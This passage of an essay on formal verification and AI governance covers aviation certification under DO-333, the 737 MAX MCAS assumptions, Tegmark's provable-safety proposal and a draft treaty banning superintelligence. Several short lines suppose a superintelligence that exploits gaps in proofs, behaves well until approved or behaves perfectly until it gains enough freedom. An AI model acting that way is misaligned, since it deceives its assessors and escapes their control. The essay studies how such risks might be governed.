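The engineer proves that the code does this for every x, and justifies every assumption in the proof, such as the range of values a sensor can send. She also checks that the cases cover every value of x without overlapping. If she had forgotten the last case, a function that returned 400 for an input of 400 could have had a valid proof. She then shows that y depends only on x. Finally, somebody has to use other means to look for code with no purpose, because DO-333 does not accept formal analysis for that step.

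None of this shows that 25 degrees is the right limit. Moy and Ledinot say that formal methods cannot solve the general problem of finding missing requirements.

Airbus has used such proofs in place of some tests of individual functions on the A380 and A350 airliners and the A400M military transport. It kept its high-level requirements in ordinary language, so its engineers still tested the assembled software, including its timing and its behaviour on the hardware. They also had to check that the compiler preserved what they had proved about the C code. Dassault, which makes business jets, tried proof on programs of about 50,000 lines. Its tools proved a few hundred conditions that engineers had previously justified by hand because testing them would have been costly and inconclusive.

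Moy and Ledinot report that proof was cost-effective at both companies, because engineers can cheaply repeat a proof when the software changes. Some of the paper's authors work for these companies or for a firm that sells verification tools, so the savings may be smaller elsewhere. Accepting proofs also took regulators some effort. In 2012 NASA commissioned Boeing and Rockwell Collins to write worked examples for applicants and certification authorities, because people expected to need more guidance than DO-333 gave (NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies*).

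### Neural networks in 2026

DO-178C also requires engineers to trace all the code to requirements. They cannot do this for a neural network, since no requirement explains the value of any one of the 13,000 parameters in a collision-avoidance network. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has been working since 2019 on a standard for learned components. In slides from August 2025, the committee aimed to publish the standard in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), but its web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026.

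The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, published its first proposal on AI in November 2025. It contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. Bailey (2025) reports in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that the proposal encourages "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas" and that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the specifications to each area of aviation. In a paper for a conference in September 2026, EASA (2026) still called the latest edition of its guidance "proposed". The FAA, the US regulator, does not appear to have issued detailed rules for learned components. So regulators who have accepted proofs about ordinary code for years are still working out what evidence to accept for neural networks millions of times smaller than a frontier model.

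### The assessment above the software

Before anyone verifies the code, the manufacturer carries out a safety assessment of the whole aircraft. Its engineers list the ways each function can fail and classify each failure by its effects, as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. They trace the consequences of each part's failure and identify the combinations of failures that could cause each accident. The class determines how rare the failure must be and how strictly DO-178C applies to the software involved. For catastrophic failures, the customary limit is one in a billion flight hours. The FAA then reviews the assessment.

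A proof under DO-333 assumes that the result of this process is correct. If the engineers misclassify a failure or miss one of its causes, the software's requirements may be wrong, but a proof that the software meets them will still be valid.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show what can go wrong above the software. The aircraft's larger engines tended to push its nose up when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was already high. Boeing added a function called MCAS that countered this by moving the stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigators, describes the rule. With α for the angle that a sensor reports and θ for a threshold that depends on speed, MCAS acts if

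the autopilot is off, the flaps are retracted and α > θ.

If the pilots reversed the movement and α stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees higher than the right one, and 157 people died in the crash.

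A proof of the MCAS program would have shown that it commands "nose down" exactly when the rule requires it. The NTSB's account gives no reason to think it did anything else on either flight. Moy and Ledinot wrote in 2013 that, since the standard's introduction in 1992, nobody had died because aircraft software failed to implement its requirements. The two crashes probably don't contradict that claim, since the requirements themselves were at fault.

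One faulty assumption concerned the sensors. The aircraft had two, but MCAS relied on one at a time. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* quotes the Indonesian investigators as saying that this made MCAS vulnerable to a false reading. To prove that MCAS acts only when the true angle is high, an engineer would have had to assume that a single sensor is always accurate, and DO-333 would have required them to justify that assumption. A better rule is to act only if both readings exceed a threshold θ. An engineer can then prove that, as long as at least one sensor is accurate to within 1 degree, MCAS acts only if the true angle is above θ − 1. Boeing's redesign does compare the two sensors. Formal methods could have helped here, but only if somebody had first written the requirement about the true angle.

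The other faulty assumptions concerned the pilots. Boeing classified unintended MCAS movements in normal flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would easily recognise the problem, could counter it without exceptional skill or strength, would immediately re-trim the aircraft and would follow a memorised procedure. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* adds that Boeing followed FAA guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air pilots took longer.

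Boeing had tested the pilots' response in a simulator by moving the stabiliser directly, without simulating a faulty sensor. In the real flights, the same false reading that triggered MCAS also made the control column shake and set off warnings that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB found that the crews' responses differed from one another and from what Boeing had assumed. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a crew facing the same fault had landed safely after switching off the electric control of the stabiliser.

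A proof can include the pilots as part of the closed loop. Suppose each activation moves the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees and the pilots reverse only 2 degrees of that. After ten activations the stabiliser is 5 degrees out of position. To prove that the aircraft stays controllable, a verifier would have to assume that the pilots nearly always reverse the whole movement. The proof would have made this assumption explicit but could not have shown that it was true. In 2002, 16 years before the first crash, a study by the FAA and industry warned that the existing ways of assessing human error were not very satisfactory.

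An independent regulator also missed these errors because it shared the assumptions. AIN's *Lion Air Crash Report Cites Failures* (2019) reports that Indonesian investigators found the assumptions about pilots were consistent with industry guidelines but "turned out to be incorrect".

### Tegmark's proposal to make unproved AGI illegal

Max Tegmark proposed in *Provably Safe AI*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across cognitive tasks, should be illegal without provable safety bounds, or "quantitative safety bounds at least". He compared this to American drug law, which does not let a company sell a drug without figures on how many people will suffer side effects.

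His main reason is Tegmark and Omohundro's argument that even a superintelligence cannot do what is provably impossible. Guardrails that only try to prevent harm are not enough, because a malicious AGI would very likely find and exploit any weakness a proof had not ruled out.

He also argues that the demand is realistic. He expects AI to transform how people write programs and proofs, and notes that a checker for one proof language takes only 350 lines of code. If an AI cannot write the program people want, they can train a neural network to do the task and use another AI to extract the method it learned. In his toy example, a network learned to add binary numbers, an automatic tool turned its method into ordinary code, and a verifier proved that the code adds any two numbers correctly. He suspects that most of a large language model's parameters store facts, so only a small part would need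 a proof.

Parts of this have held up well, since AI systems now write proofs far better than they did when he spoke. The weak step is still the one from binary addition to a language model. Addition has an exact specification that everybody accepts, but nobody has an exact specification of what a chatbot should do, and extracting a network's algorithm does not provide one.

The comparison with medicines supports requiring the maker to quantify a product's risks before selling it, and having somebody else check the figures. That is a weaker principle than he wants. Regulators accept bounds on side effects from clinical trials, which test a drug on a sample of patients who resemble future patients. They also approve some drugs with severe side effects, such as those for cancer, when the benefit is large enough. A law that required only a bound would allow an AGI with a proved risk of 30 percent,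 so it would need a limit as well. Patients can also refuse a drug, whereas everyone would share the risk from an AGI.

### A draft treaty and how it would end

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a complete draft treaty for a ban. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute presented a shorter version at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). They wrote it to show what the prohibition in the Statement on Superintelligence could look like in practice.

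The treaty would limit the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used in training. Training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, and training between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The 10²⁴ limit is low, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so nobody could quickly break the limit on an unmonitored cluster.

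The treaty also restricts research, because the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that now needs 10²⁴ operations would need about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, which is below even the monitored range. Narrow uses such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars would remain legal.

Enforcement would begin with inspectors at the data centres, intelligence gathering and protection for whistleblowers. A country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours. If a country or group went ahead anyway, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, launch cyberattacks or military strikes on its AI hardware, even if the country had never signed. Throughout the paper, "verification" means checking that people comply, not proving anything about software.

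Scher and colleagues leave open the exact conditions for ending the ban, but they suggest several: a research field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems, an established consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single, globally monitored project to build it. Leaders might also want solutions to problems such as unemployment and the concentration of power. They do not list formal proof, although it could contribute to the consensus.

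The draft treaty has no end date, and the legal decision to lift the ban would be political. Only a consensus of the Executive Council, which starts with the United States and China as its two members, can amend the treaty. This protects against lifting the ban too early. But a government that believed its rival would benefit more from superintelligence could refuse a sound proof, and the treaty sets no scientific test that would oblige it to give a reason.

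### Proof as a legal condition

No published proposal for a ban appears to name formal proof as a condition for lifting it. Bloomington's resolution comes close by using the word "guarantee", and Tegmark's proposal is similar in substance, although he would accept numbers without a proof. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, who also worked on the treaty, proposes lifting a halt once humanity has "justified confidence" that advanced AI will not cause a catastrophe.

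The idea of requiring proof before launch is older than these proposals. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) reports that some researchers wanted mathematical proof that an AI's goals were safe before anyone started a system that could improve itself. Others opposed this and preferred to steer the system's goals towards safety while it improved. The paper notes that requiring proof could delay the launch, and that such a delay would be in the spirit of the precautionary principle. It does not propose a ban, but the disagreement resembles the one between Dean Ball and Simeon over the words "until proven safe".

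Lawmakers have practical reasons to avoid naming proof as a condition. A statute that required a proof would have to specify what must be proved, since a company could satisfy a vague requirement with a theorem about a minor component. Requiring scientific consensus instead lets experts reject such a theorem, but it is a much less definite condition.

### An airliner and a superintelligence

| | Airliner software | Superintelligence |
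|---|---|---|
| Operating history | Decades of flights, with public investigations of crashes | None |
| Hazards | Agreed classes, each with a permitted rate | No agreed list |
| Authority | National regulators, who rely heavily on the manufacturer's analysis | None yet; the draft treaty proposes two governments with AI industries of their own |
| Function | A fixed task with a limited set of outputs | Essentially any cognitive task |
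| Behaviour towards the assessors | Takes no notice of them | May search for gaps or behave well until approved |

The operating history may matter most, because it is how aviation corrects its assumptions. After the second MAX crash, regulators grounded the aircraft, and the NTSB recommended that manufacturers reconsider the same assumptions for other airliners. The two crashes that showed the assumptions were wrong killed 346 people. A comparable mistake about a superintelligence might leave nobody to correct it, so scientists would have to get the assumptions right without an operating history to learn from.

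Agreement is also slow even where it is easiest to reach. In June 2026, SAE International was still publishing explanations of ARP4754B, its guide to developing aircraft systems. SAE's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026) describes its own contents as recommendations, not regulatory requirements.

### What scientists would have to agree on

If somebody published a proof that a superintelligence was safe, scientists could settle within days or weeks whether the certificate was valid. They would then have to agree on four other matters:

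- **The specification.** Philosophers, religious groups and governments could all dispute what counts as harm, and so could anyone who would be worse off under the chosen default. Scientific expertise can't settle this, which is one reason for the Statement's second condition of public support.
- **The world model.** Experts in every subject the model covers could dispute it, from biologists to economists. A rival government might have data that contradict it and choose not to publish them.
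- **The trusted base.** Hardware engineers and security researchers could find flaws in the chips, the compiler or the checker. Intelligence agencies may already know of some and have an interest in keeping quiet.
- **The acceptable risk.** Everybody exposed to the risk has a claim to be heard, and the builders would probably accept more than others.

A proof cannot settle disagreement about its assumptions. Suppose it shows that the risk is at most one in a million if the model and the trusted base are right. One scientist thinks there is a 0.1 percent chance that either is wrong, and another thinks the chance is 20 percent. If neither can say what would happen in that case, the first can conclude only that the risk is at most about 0.1 percent, and the second only that it is at most about 20 percent, even though both accept the proof.

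There is also no obvious number for the acceptable risk. Scher and colleagues call a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable but do not say what chance would be acceptable. With 8 billion people alive, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction per year amounts to an average of 8,000 deaths a year, while airliner crashes typically kill a few hundred. Matching the airliner death toll would require a risk of about one in 25 million per year. Someone who expects a superintelligence to cure major diseases might accept a higher risk, and someone who also counts the people who would never be born might insist on a much lower one.

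Consensus may be hard to reach even on a modest version of the idea, since Ammann considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

### Partial permission

Regulators rarely have to choose between banning a technology and allowing every use of it. Under DO-333, a proof earns certification credit only for the tests it replaces. Aviation regulators have also extended permissions step by step. Twin-engine airliners once had to stay within 60 minutes of an airport, and US regulators raised the limit to 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 in 1988 as engines became more reliable.

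The same principle could apply to AI. A proof that a DNA synthesiser makes only sequences on an approved list would justify running that machine, and a proof that a dosing program stays within the doctors' limits would justify using that program, whoever or whatever wrote it. Neither proof would justify letting the AI that wrote the program give advice or run a laboratory. Barnett and Scher would similarly let systems with minimal risk run during a halt, such as narrow ones or ones with a convincing safety case. Proving specific limits like these seems the most sensible use of proofs under a ban, because nobody has to define harm in general.

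Step-by-step permission is much harder to apply to the superintelligence itself. The Statement's signers want to stop its development, and once a company has trained such a system for one permitted use, somebody could steal a copy and use it for anything. The permission and the proof would therefore both have to cover the system's training and storage as well as its use. Step-by-step permission works for aircraft partly because an engine failure on a short route is usually survivable and provides evidence about longer routes, but a superintelligence trying to gain more freedom could behave perfectly at every step until it had enough.

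A ban would also prevent some proofs from being completed before it ends, because nobody can prove anything about the parameters of a network that nobody is allowed to train. People could still prepare proofs about the parts that do not depend on the network, such as the kernel, the agent framework and the checker, and about the limits on the equipment the system may control. Proving anything that depends on what the system has learned would require training it first, under an exception to the ban. Whoever granted that exception would have to rely on evidence other than a proof about the finished system. Barnett and Scher list as an open question the conditions under which a highly secure, monitored project could safely continue during a moratorium.
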